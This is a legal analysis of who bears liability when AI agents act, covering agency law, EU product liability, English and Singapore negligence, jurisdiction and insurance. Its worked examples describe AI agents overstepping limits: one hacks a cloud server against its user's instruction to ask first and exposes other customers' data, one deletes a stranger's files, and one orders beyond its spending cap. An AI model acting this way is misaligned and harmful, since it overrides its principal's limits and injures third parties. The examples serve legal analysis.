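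Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. Moffatt, the customer, had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and should have paid 979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of 650.88, plus interest and fees.

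The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. The tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract, and its decision does not bind other courts. The same reasoning could apply if a purchasing agent falsely told a supplier that its spending limit was 50,000 euros. Even without a contract, the supplier might have a claim for its losses against whoever was responsible for the statement.

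As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a purchase by an agent built on a language model binds its principal. The closest recent decision is the August ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity, but it interprets anti-hacking laws and only hints at how the same judges might treat a contract.

### What authors expect

In law, an agent is a person or company with the power to act for another, and agency law governs that relationship. Authors disagree about whether agency law should apply to AI agents by analogy, or whether software is just a tool, like a fax machine.

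Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard 2006 summary of US agency law, takes the second view. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reports that DeMott regards an AI agent as an instrumentality that its developer creates and its user deploys, not as the legal agent of either. Mik agrees, and complains that scholars and regulators assume software must be an agent in law because engineers call it one. The guide to the Model Law also treats automated systems as tools.

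The best argument for this view is that it puts the risk on the party that can control it. The machine maker chose the agent, wrote its instructions and can test it, while the supplier sees only an order. Software also cannot do what agency law requires of an agent, because it cannot agree to serve the principal loyally and has no money to pay a supplier it has misled. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, sees this gap as the main problem with AI agents that control digital wallets, because they can move money without becoming legally responsible for it.

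The best argument for the analogy is that agency law already has detailed rules for someone who uses judgement and exceeds their instructions. Suppose a human buyer decides to order 1,000 bearings, a decision a fax machine could not make. A court would first check her actual authority, meaning what the company had allowed her to do. It would then check for apparent authority, which exists if the company's own words or conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe she had permission. Her own assurances would not be enough. These rules protect a careful supplier and give weight to any limit it knew about.

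Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, uses agency law instead to identify what can go wrong, then looks for solutions in software engineering. For the bearings, that would mean a budget counter that blocks the order before it reaches the supplier.

The two views conflict less if a separate company runs the agent. The US operator is a legal person, so it can be the machine maker's legal agent and use the AI as its tool. The guide to the Model Law allows for this, since article 7 leaves agency law in place and a person may use a system on someone else's behalf. A court could then apply the rules on authority directly to the operator. But many software providers state in their terms that they do not act for their customers. If the operator does the same, a court may treat it as a supplier of software and the machine maker as the direct user.

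### The order for 48,000 euros

Whether the principal is bound depends mostly on what the supplier knew about the agent's mandate. The table below gives the likely result under each view. No court has ruled on these cases.

| The supplier | If the AI agent is a tool | If the rules on authority apply |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mandate | Machine maker not bound | Machine maker not bound |
| Could have read it but did not | Bound in Singapore today unless the supplier behaved badly; probably not bound under article 8 | Probably not bound if checking was easy and usual |
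| Saw no mandate | Bound | Bound only if the machine maker's own conduct suggested that the agent had authority |

A supplier that read the mandate should lose under both views. Agency law does not protect someone who knows that the agent lacks authority. Under the tool view, a supplier that has read "up to 20,000 euros" in a mandate signed by the machine maker cannot reasonably take an order for 48,000 as what the machine maker wants. It should not help the supplier to point out that the machine maker was wrong only about how its agent would behave, much like the customers who wrongly trusted Quoine's exchange. A supplier that telephoned before the first order and received a letter with the limit is in the same position.

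The hardest case is one where the supplier could have read the mandate because it came with the order, but the supplier's software checked only the signatures. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained that, at common law, the supplier loses only if it actually knew of a mistake about a term or shut its eyes to the obvious. Singapore's courts can also help the mistaken party if the supplier merely should have noticed the mistake, but only if the supplier behaved unconscionably. Article 8 is stricter because it requires only that the supplier should have known.

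What a supplier should have known will change with business practice. Few suppliers can automatically read an agent's mandate in 2026, so a court may well excuse a supplier that didn't read it. In a few years, ignoring an attached mandate could look as careless as ignoring the second page of a letter. Failing to follow a link to an obscure registry would be easier to excuse. If an employee had switched off the check on the agent's limits to win more orders, a court could find that the supplier deliberately avoided knowing them.

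If the supplier saw no mandate, the two views lead to opposite results for a first order. Under the tool view, the cap is an internal matter, and the machine maker has to pay. Under agency law, the machine maker does not have to pay, because a supplier that has never dealt with it has only the agent's own claim to authority. But if the machine maker has already paid for three orders of 45,000 euros from the same agent without complaint, the supplier could reasonably believe that the agent had authority, and the machine maker could have to pay.

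If the machine maker is not bound, the supplier may have a claim against the US operator. In Germany and Singapore, someone who claims to act for another without authority is generally liable to the other side, unless that side knew the authority was missing. German law also protects the supposed agent if the other side should have known. Holding the operator liable makes sense when the supplier saw no mandate, because the operator could easily have attached one.

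The machine maker can also approve the order afterwards, which agency law calls ratification. It may do so without meaning to, for example by installing the bearings in its machines. Under German law, the supplier can ask the machine maker to decide, and silence for two weeks counts as a refusal. A court would not normally reduce the order to the 416 bearings within the cap. The supplier should therefore ask for confirmation before it ships.

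Applying agency law to the operator seems the best solution where the operator really acts for its customer. A limit that the supplier saw then applies, and the operator is responsible for any limit it failed to show. Where a company runs its own agent, treating the agent as a tool, with an exception like article 8, is fairer to suppliers because there is no intermediary.

### Which country's law governs

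Conflict-of-laws rules determine whether a court may hear a cross-border case and which country's law applies. UNCITRAL's overview lists both Germany and Singapore as parties to the UN sales convention (CISG), which applies automatically to most sales of goods between businesses in its member states. The convention covers the sale itself, including offer, acceptance and the duties of buyer and seller. The buyer and seller can exclude it, and many standard terms do.

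The CISG does not settle whether an agent had authority or whether a mistake makes a contract invalid, so national law governs the dispute over the 48,000 euros. If the parties have not chosen a law, a German court would apply the EU's Rome I regulation and, for a sale of goods, normally use the law of the seller's country, which is Singapore. A Singapore court would apply the law of the country most closely connected with the contract.

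Rome I does not cover whether an agent can bind a principal, so Germany applies its own rule. If the principal has chosen a law to govern the agent's authority, and both the agent and the other side know of the choice, that law applies. Otherwise, if the agent is acting in the course of its own business, the law of the place where it is based normally applies, provided the other side could recognise that place. If a German court treated the US operator as the legal agent, it might therefore apply a US state's law to the authority and Singapore law to the rest. A Singapore court would probably apply the law governing the sale to the supplier's claim that the operator had apparent authority.

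The machine maker can avoid much of this by adding a line to the mandate that German law governs the agent's authority. A German court would uphold that choice of law against any supplier that had read the line. Adding it costs nothing, and the supplier's software can check it along with the spending limit.

The agent may also accept a choice of law. Suppose the supplier's web shop has terms that choose Singapore law, and the agent ticks the box to accept them. Under Rome I, the court applies the law named in the clause, here Singapore law, to decide whether the parties agreed to the clause. The machine maker can rely on German law to show that it did not consent, but only if it would be unreasonable to judge its conduct by Singapore law. A company that sent an agent to shop in Singapore would find that hard to argue.

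If the order binds the machine maker, an ordinary choice-of-law clause will usually bind it too. If the mandate forbids the agent to accept foreign law, the result would depend, as with the spending cap, on whether the supplier knew of the restriction. Even a valid clause may change less than the supplier expects, because German courts normally treat the choice of a member state's law as including the CISG unless the clause excludes it.

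For regular trade, the two companies can have people sign a short framework agreement before the agent places any orders. In it, they could choose the governing law, list the keys whose signatures count, and make orders above 20,000 euros valid only after a named employee confirms them. Article 7 of the Model Law would give such an agreed procedure priority, but ordinary contract law already lets the companies make one. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute, which hosts the project, had not approved the May draft.

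## Who is liable for harm in another country, and where to sue

A framework agreement helps only the companies that sign it, but an agent can also harm people who have never dealt with its principal. Suppose a self-employed freight broker in Utrecht keeps her files in an online folder and sends carriers a link to the price lists in it. She has accidentally let anyone with the link edit the folder. On 21 December 2026 the purchasing agent follows the link to compare freight prices. It mistakes the folder for its own workspace and clears it, deleting 2,300 client files and her family photographs.

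Recovering the client files costs her 2,600 euros and the photographs 400. She also loses 15,000 euros in commissions while she cannot work, for a total loss of 18,000 euros. She has no contract with the machine maker, the US operator or the model's developer, so her claim must rest on the rules for defective products or on tort law, which covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract.

### Defective products in the EU

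The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, meaning they must pay even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, and scholars disagreed about whether those rules covered software.

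The new rules explicitly cover software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. If the US operator first offers release 4.3 of its agent in the EU on 14 December, it will probably count as the manufacturer of that release. The developer will probably count as the manufacturer of the AI model, which is a component of the agent. A company that builds an agent for its own use is also a manufacturer.

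If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If several companies are liable, she can demand the full amount from any of them, and none can use a contract to avoid liability.

The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The Directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the liability, so an operator whose agent is unreasonably easy to hijack cannot avoid liability just by blaming the hijacker.

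Several rules make the victim's case easier to prove. Once the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, and can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

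Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is any data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. If the agent had ruined a laptop that the broker used for both work and family, she could claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it. Purely financial losses are not covered by themselves.

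### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Directive leaves other national claims in place, so the broker can still sue anyone whose carelessness caused her loss. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. According to Fossati's *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU*, its two main provisions would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage and, in certain cases, presume that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's output.

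A European Parliament committee considered the proposed law premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In February 2025, the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

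The proposal would have helped the broker less than its title suggests. An agent that buys bearings is not normally a high-risk system, so she would have gained no special right to evidence. She would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault.

### Carelessness under English law

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement does not bind courts, but a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects it to be highly influential.

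The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the AI supply chain. A victim who has no contract with the defendant would mainly sue in negligence. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm and that developers of narrow applications will often owe a duty. Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed, because a model has so many possible uses that a victim may be unable to show that the developer should have foreseen the one that harmed her.

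A&O Shearman's *AI liability* points out that a developer that sends out updates to fix dangers may be more likely to have accepted a duty of care. This could discourage updates, but the firm's lawyers think that a developer that leaves a known danger in place runs the greater risk.

According to the statement, a court can also draw conclusions in the victim's favour if the defendant failed to keep records. This would help the broker if the operator had deleted its logs, but not if the logs existed and showed a mistake that nobody could explain.

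Strict liability is much narrower in England than in the EU. In England, it generally applies only if the AI is part of a physical product, such as a car, and causes death, injury or damage to private property. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing whether it should also cover software that is not part of a physical product.

### Alice and the midnight booking

Singapore has produced the most detailed worked example. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 members of the country's legal community between March and May and summarised their discussions in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026).

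In the example, Alice asks a personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told it to ask her before any high-impact action. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the service's servers. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent describes the hack as a high-impact action but notes that Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full.

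The group went through the elements of negligence and found difficulties at each:

- **Duty of care.** Everyone involved could foresee that carelessness might cause damage. But the company that provides the agent may have no close enough relationship with the victims, since otherwise it would owe a duty to the whole world.
- **Reasonable care.** The group asked what each party controlled. The model's developer could train it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and the provider could test the agent and build in an approval step. Alice could write clear limits. Watching the agent constantly would be a heavy burden for her.
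- **Causation.** The written reasoning suggests that the agent ignored Alice's instruction, so a better instruction might have changed nothing. But such reasoning is not a reliable record of why a model acted.
- **Foreseeable loss.** The law asks whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A company with a trading agent can foresee financial losses, even if it does not expect the agent to cause them by stealing. A booking assistant that hacks a server may be too far from anything its makers could expect.

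Some members replied that everyone now knows agents do unexpected things, so whoever deploys one accepts that risk. The group also considered cases where every party had taken reasonable care and negligence law would therefore leave the victims with their losses. A majority still thought existing law could deal with many cases, but accepted that claimants would face serious practical difficulties.

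The freight broker has a stronger case than Alice's victims. Deleting files is an ordinary risk of any software that can edit a folder, and a confirmation step before mass deletion is an easy precaution to add. But the broker would have to prove that the operator left this step out or built it badly.

### US law and the "phantom agent"

In the United States, liability for such harm depends mostly on state law. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian statute, AB 316, signed in October 2025. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the victim was partly to blame, and the statute does not create strict liability. In a 2025 case about the death of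 a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed without deciding who was right.

Lee and colleagues also summarise a white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, published by Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics. Gervais and Nay call AI systems "phantom agents" because they act in ways that affect people's rights but cannot be responsible. Courts already infer a person's intent from conduct and attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional in the same practical sense, and then attribute that conduct to a developer, operator or user.

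They propose five factors for deciding when to do so: how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was used. In the broker's case, the agent went far beyond its instructions, but it didn't encourage her to rely on it and was doing ordinary commercial work. The result would be uncertain, and it would matter only for wrongs that require intent, such as deliberately interfering with someone's property. A claim for carelessness does not require intent. The factors are not yet a legal test, and they do not determine which of several companies should pay.

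The table compares the rules for a victim without a contract.

| Rules | Who can be liable | What the victim must prove | Which losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of the product or a defective component, and importers and representatives of foreign manufacturers | A defect, damage and the link between them, with help from presumptions | Death, injury, property not used exclusively for work, and private data |
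| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Anyone at fault under national law | Fault and damage, with the causal link sometimes presumed | Whatever national law covers |
| English law, as the UKJT describes it | Careless users, often developers of narrow applications, rarely developers of general models | Duty, carelessness, causation and foreseeability | Injury and property damage, but purely financial loss only in limited cases |
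| Singapore law, as IMDA describes it | Anyone who fails to take reasonable care of what they control | The same as in England | Foreseeable types of loss, including financial loss if the parties' relationship is close enough |
| US state law | Developers, operators and users, who in California cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Usually carelessness or a defect, and causation | Injury and property damage, but often not purely financial loss |

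### Which court may hear the case

The broker would like to sue in the Netherlands, in her own language. If the defendant is based in the EU, the Brussels Ia regulation determines which courts she can use. She can always sue a company in its home country, which for the machine maker is Germany. For torts, she can also sue in the place where the harmful event occurred. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this as either the place of the damage or the place of the act that caused it.

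It is hard to say where the deletion of files caused harm. The broker used them in Utrecht, the storage company may have kept them on a server in Ireland, and the agent ran in the United States. A Dutch court would probably accept Utrecht as the place of harm, because losing the files directly disrupted her work there. Her lost commissions alone might not be enough, because the Court of Justice has held that a claimant cannot sue at home merely because a financial loss shows up in a bank account there.

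Fossati points out that these rules apply only to defendants based in a member state. A Dutch court would apply Dutch jurisdiction rules to the US operator and the developer, and those rules also allow a claim if the harmful event occurred in the Netherlands. The claimant could therefore probably bring all three claims there.

She could also sue the US companies in a US court. That would avoid some enforcement problems, but each side there normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. The court could also decline the case if it thought a Dutch court was much better placed to hear it.

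### Which country's law applies

A Dutch or German court would use the EU's Rome II regulation to decide which country's law governs a negligence claim. The general rule is that the law of the country where the direct damage occurs applies, wherever the defendant acted. If the court places the damage in Utrecht, it will apply Dutch law. This would suit the broker, because Dutch law compensates financial loss caused by negligence more readily than German law. German lawyers also disagree about whether files on another company's server count as the user's property.

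Rome II has separate rules for product claims. A German court would start with the law of the country where the victim lives, but only if the product was on the market there. If the victim lives in the Netherlands and the operator sells its agent in Germany but not in the Netherlands, the court would turn to the law of the country where the product was acquired, and might apply German law.

A Dutch court would not use that rule, because the Netherlands belongs to an older treaty, the 1973 Hague convention on product liability, which takes priority. Under the convention, Dutch law normally applies if the victim lives and suffers the damage in the Netherlands, unless the operator proves that it could not reasonably have foreseen that its products would be on sale there. The court might then apply the law of the operator's home state in the United States. The convention's definition of a product,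 written in 1973, may not include software.

The same claim could therefore fall under Dutch, German or American law, depending on where the operator sells its agent and where the broker sues. If a US state's law applies, the broker loses the Directive's presumptions. Fossati notes that the Directive, unlike the AI Act, doesn't specify when it covers foreign companies and depends on these older rules.

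### Whether she can collect the money

A Dutch judgment against the machine maker is easy to enforce, because Brussels Ia lets the broker take it to the German enforcement authorities without first asking a German court to approve it.

No such arrangement exists with the United States. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to enforce many of each other's civil judgments, and has been in force for the EU since September 2023. The United States signed it in 2022 but does not appear to have ratified it.

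Even ratification might not help the broker. For torts, the convention covers judgments about death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm happened in the court's country. Her files are not tangible, and the operator will argue that the agent acted in the United States. The convention also excludes defamation, so it would not cover a claim over a blog post like the one about Scott Shambaugh.

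She would therefore need a court in the operator's home state to recognise the Dutch judgment under that state's law. Most states enforce foreign judgments for money, but they first check whether the defendant had enough connection with the foreign country to be sued there. An operator whose only European customer is German has a fairly good argument that it had too little connection with the Netherlands. Svantesson's *AI and Private International Law* describes the general problem as a gap between states' broad claims to jurisdiction and their reluctance to enforce each other's judgments.

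### The broker against each company

The machine maker is the most convenient defendant, since it is in the EU and probably has money, but it is also the hardest to blame. It did not make the agent, so it isn't liable as its manufacturer. To prove carelessness, the broker would have to show that the maker chose an unsuitable agent, gave it dangerous instructions or ignored earlier mistakes. The mandate covers parts and freight and doesn't mention other people's files. Dutch law can also make a business liable for the fault of a contractor that works as part of that business, but courts apply this rule narrowly, and the broker would first have to prove the operator's fault.

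The US operator is the most promising defendant on the merits. It connected the agent to the tools that delete files and could have required confirmation. Under the Directive she would not have to prove carelessness, but her client files are professional data. That excludes the 2,600 euros for recovering them and the 15,000 euros in lost commissions. What remains is the 400 euros for the photographs:

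400 / 18,000 ≈ 2.2% of her loss.

If she ran her business through a company, the company could claim nothing under the Directive, because it is not a natural person.

For the other 17,600 euros, she has to prove the operator's fault under national law. The small claim may still help because it gives her a right to evidence about the defect. If she brings both claims together, the same documents might show that the operator had removed a confirmation step. But the court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it may hesitate to order a large search of logs for a claim about some photographs.

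The Directive is supposed to give victims somebody to sue inside the EU when the manufacturer is abroad, but this works better for physical goods than for cloud software. The operator sells directly to the machine maker, which uses the agent and does not resell it, so there may be no importer. As a fallback, the law covers companies that store and dispatch goods, but no company does that here. Unless the operator has appointed an authorised representative, the broker is left with a defendant in the United States.

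The model's developer is the most remote of the three. As the maker of a component, it is liable under the Directive only if the model itself was defective, and again only for the photographs. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the operator's agent. The reasoning in the UKJT's statement counts against a claim for carelessness, because the developer made a general model and the operator decided to let it delete files. A Dutch court need not follow that reasoning. The broker would have a stronger claim if the developer had known that the model often cleared folders without permission and had not warned its customers.

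All three can also argue that she was partly at fault because anyone could edit the folder. Under the Directive and most national laws, a court can reduce her compensation for that reason.

### Gaps that a credential can close

The broker has less evidence than this analysis assumes. Her storage company's records may show only that an unnamed visitor with the link deleted the files. A verified credential would have identified the visitor, but several of her other problems would remain.

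| Problem | Would a credential solve it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown defendant | Yes, if the storage company required it and kept a copy | It names the operator of record and the principal |
| Missing evidence | Partly | It identifies the instance, the release and the mandate, but the operator still holds the detailed logs |
| Unproven fault | No | It can show that nobody authorised the deletion, but not that anybody was careless |
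| Conflicting laws | No | The machine maker cannot choose the law for a stranger by adding a line to its mandate |
| Unenforceable judgment | No | Knowing the operator's address does not oblige a foreign court to help |
| Operator without assets | No | A company can have a perfectly valid credential and an empty bank account |

Besides names, a credential could contain promises, such as the operator's signed commitment to accept the jurisdiction of the courts in any country where its agent causes damage. US courts generally respect a defendant's consent to be sued elsewhere, so this would remove the operator's best objection to a Dutch judgment. An honest operator might sign to win the trust of foreign websites, but a dishonest one would refuse, or would sign and then go out of business.

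### The case for leaving the law alone

The UKJT and most of IMDA's group see no need for a completely new system of liability. Courts have adapted old principles to new technologies before, and Solicitors Journal gives the examples of trains and mass-produced goods. It also warns that deterring innovation now could slow the improvements that make agents less prone to error. Svantesson thinks AI adds little new to cross-border law, since courts have struggled for years to decide where harm on the internet occurs.

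This view is persuasive on legal principle. Courts don't need a new concept to hold an operator liable for leaving out an obvious safeguard. A special law for agents could also become outdated within a year or two, or create disputes about which software counts as an agent. California's statute shows that legislators can remove one bad defence and leave everything else to the courts.

The view is weaker in two situations. One is the accident for which nobody was at fault. The UKJT itself accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of highly autonomous AI liable without developing the law. The other is the small claim across a border. Suppose the broker has a 50% chance of recovering her 18,000 euros, and that her lawyers and experts will cost 12,000 euros that she cannot get back. On average, suing would leave her with

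0.5 × 18,000 − 12,000 = −3,000 euros.

The victim is better off not suing, even though the law may be on her side. If most victims are in this position, courts will get few chances to develop the law.

### Insurance, strict liability and local representatives

Legislators could require operators to insure against the harm their agents cause, as most countries do for drivers. This would protect victims against an operator without assets. For ordinary accidents it need not cost much. If one agent in a thousand causes an 18,000-euro loss each year, the average cost is

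18,000 / 1,000 = 18 euros per agent per year, before the insurer's expenses.

The main objection to insuring agents as drivers are insured is that many agents can fail at once, whereas most drivers have accidents independently. If an operator runs 10,000 copies of a faulty release, they could all delete somebody's files on the same afternoon, at a cost of 180 million euros. Insurers also have little data on how often agents cause losses. They could charge more for agents that can delete files without confirmation and limit the total they pay for one event, but with that limit, victims of a very large failure would be compensated for only part of their losses.

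Even with insurance, a victim must still prove fault, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Some people would therefore combine insurance with strict liability for the operator. Members of IMDA's group thought strict liability would spare victims from having to trace a mistake through training, design and instructions, and would give companies a reason to limit what their agents can do. The group also discussed having a single company pay the victim first and then recover the money from others in the supply chain. The operator of record would be the obvious choice for that company.

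Other members objected that strict liability traditionally applies to dangerous activities, and that the losses from a general-purpose agent have no clear limit. Strict liability would also treat careful and careless operators alike, and might make users less careful. Their colleagues answered that an operator who releases an agent knowing it to be unpredictable should not escape liability just because it took precautions. The common law's treatment of animals, which Solicitors Journal mentions as an analogy, suggests a compromise. Owners of domesticated animals are usually liable only if they were at fault or knew that the animal was dangerous, while keepers of wild animals may be strictly liable. Legislators could likewise reserve strict liability for agents with dangerous permissions and cap the amount an operator owes. Operators would still benefit from being careful, because they would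 have fewer accidents and could pay lower premiums.

A named representative in the victim's country would address a different problem, which is that the defendant is abroad. The EU's AI Act already requires providers from outside the EU to appoint one before they offer high-risk systems there. Svantesson considers the limit to high-risk systems appropriate but objects that the idea does not scale, because small companies could not afford to sell abroad if every online business needed a representative in every market. Requiring a single representative for the whole EU, and only from larger operators or those whose agents have dangerous permissions, would partly meet this objection. The representative must also be able to pay. It shares the manufacturer's liability under the Product Liability Directive, but that would be of little use to the broker if the representative had only a rented mailbox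 and no money.

An insurer could do the representative's job. EU motor insurers already have to appoint someone in each member state to handle claims from people injured abroad. EU law also lets victims sue an EU-based insurer in their home courts, if the applicable law allows a direct claim against the insurer. For agents that can delete data, make payments or publish, the best combination therefore seems to be capped strict liability for the operator and compulsory cover from such an insurer. The operator could put the policy number in the agent's credential so that websites could refuse uninsured agents.

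The new liability would have to cover professional data, or the broker would still recover only the cost of her photographs. It should also cover lost income up to the cap, since that is most of her claim. If a court then held her one-quarter responsible for leaving the folder open, the insurer would pay her

0.75 × 18,000 = 13,500 euros,

without a lawsuit in the United States.
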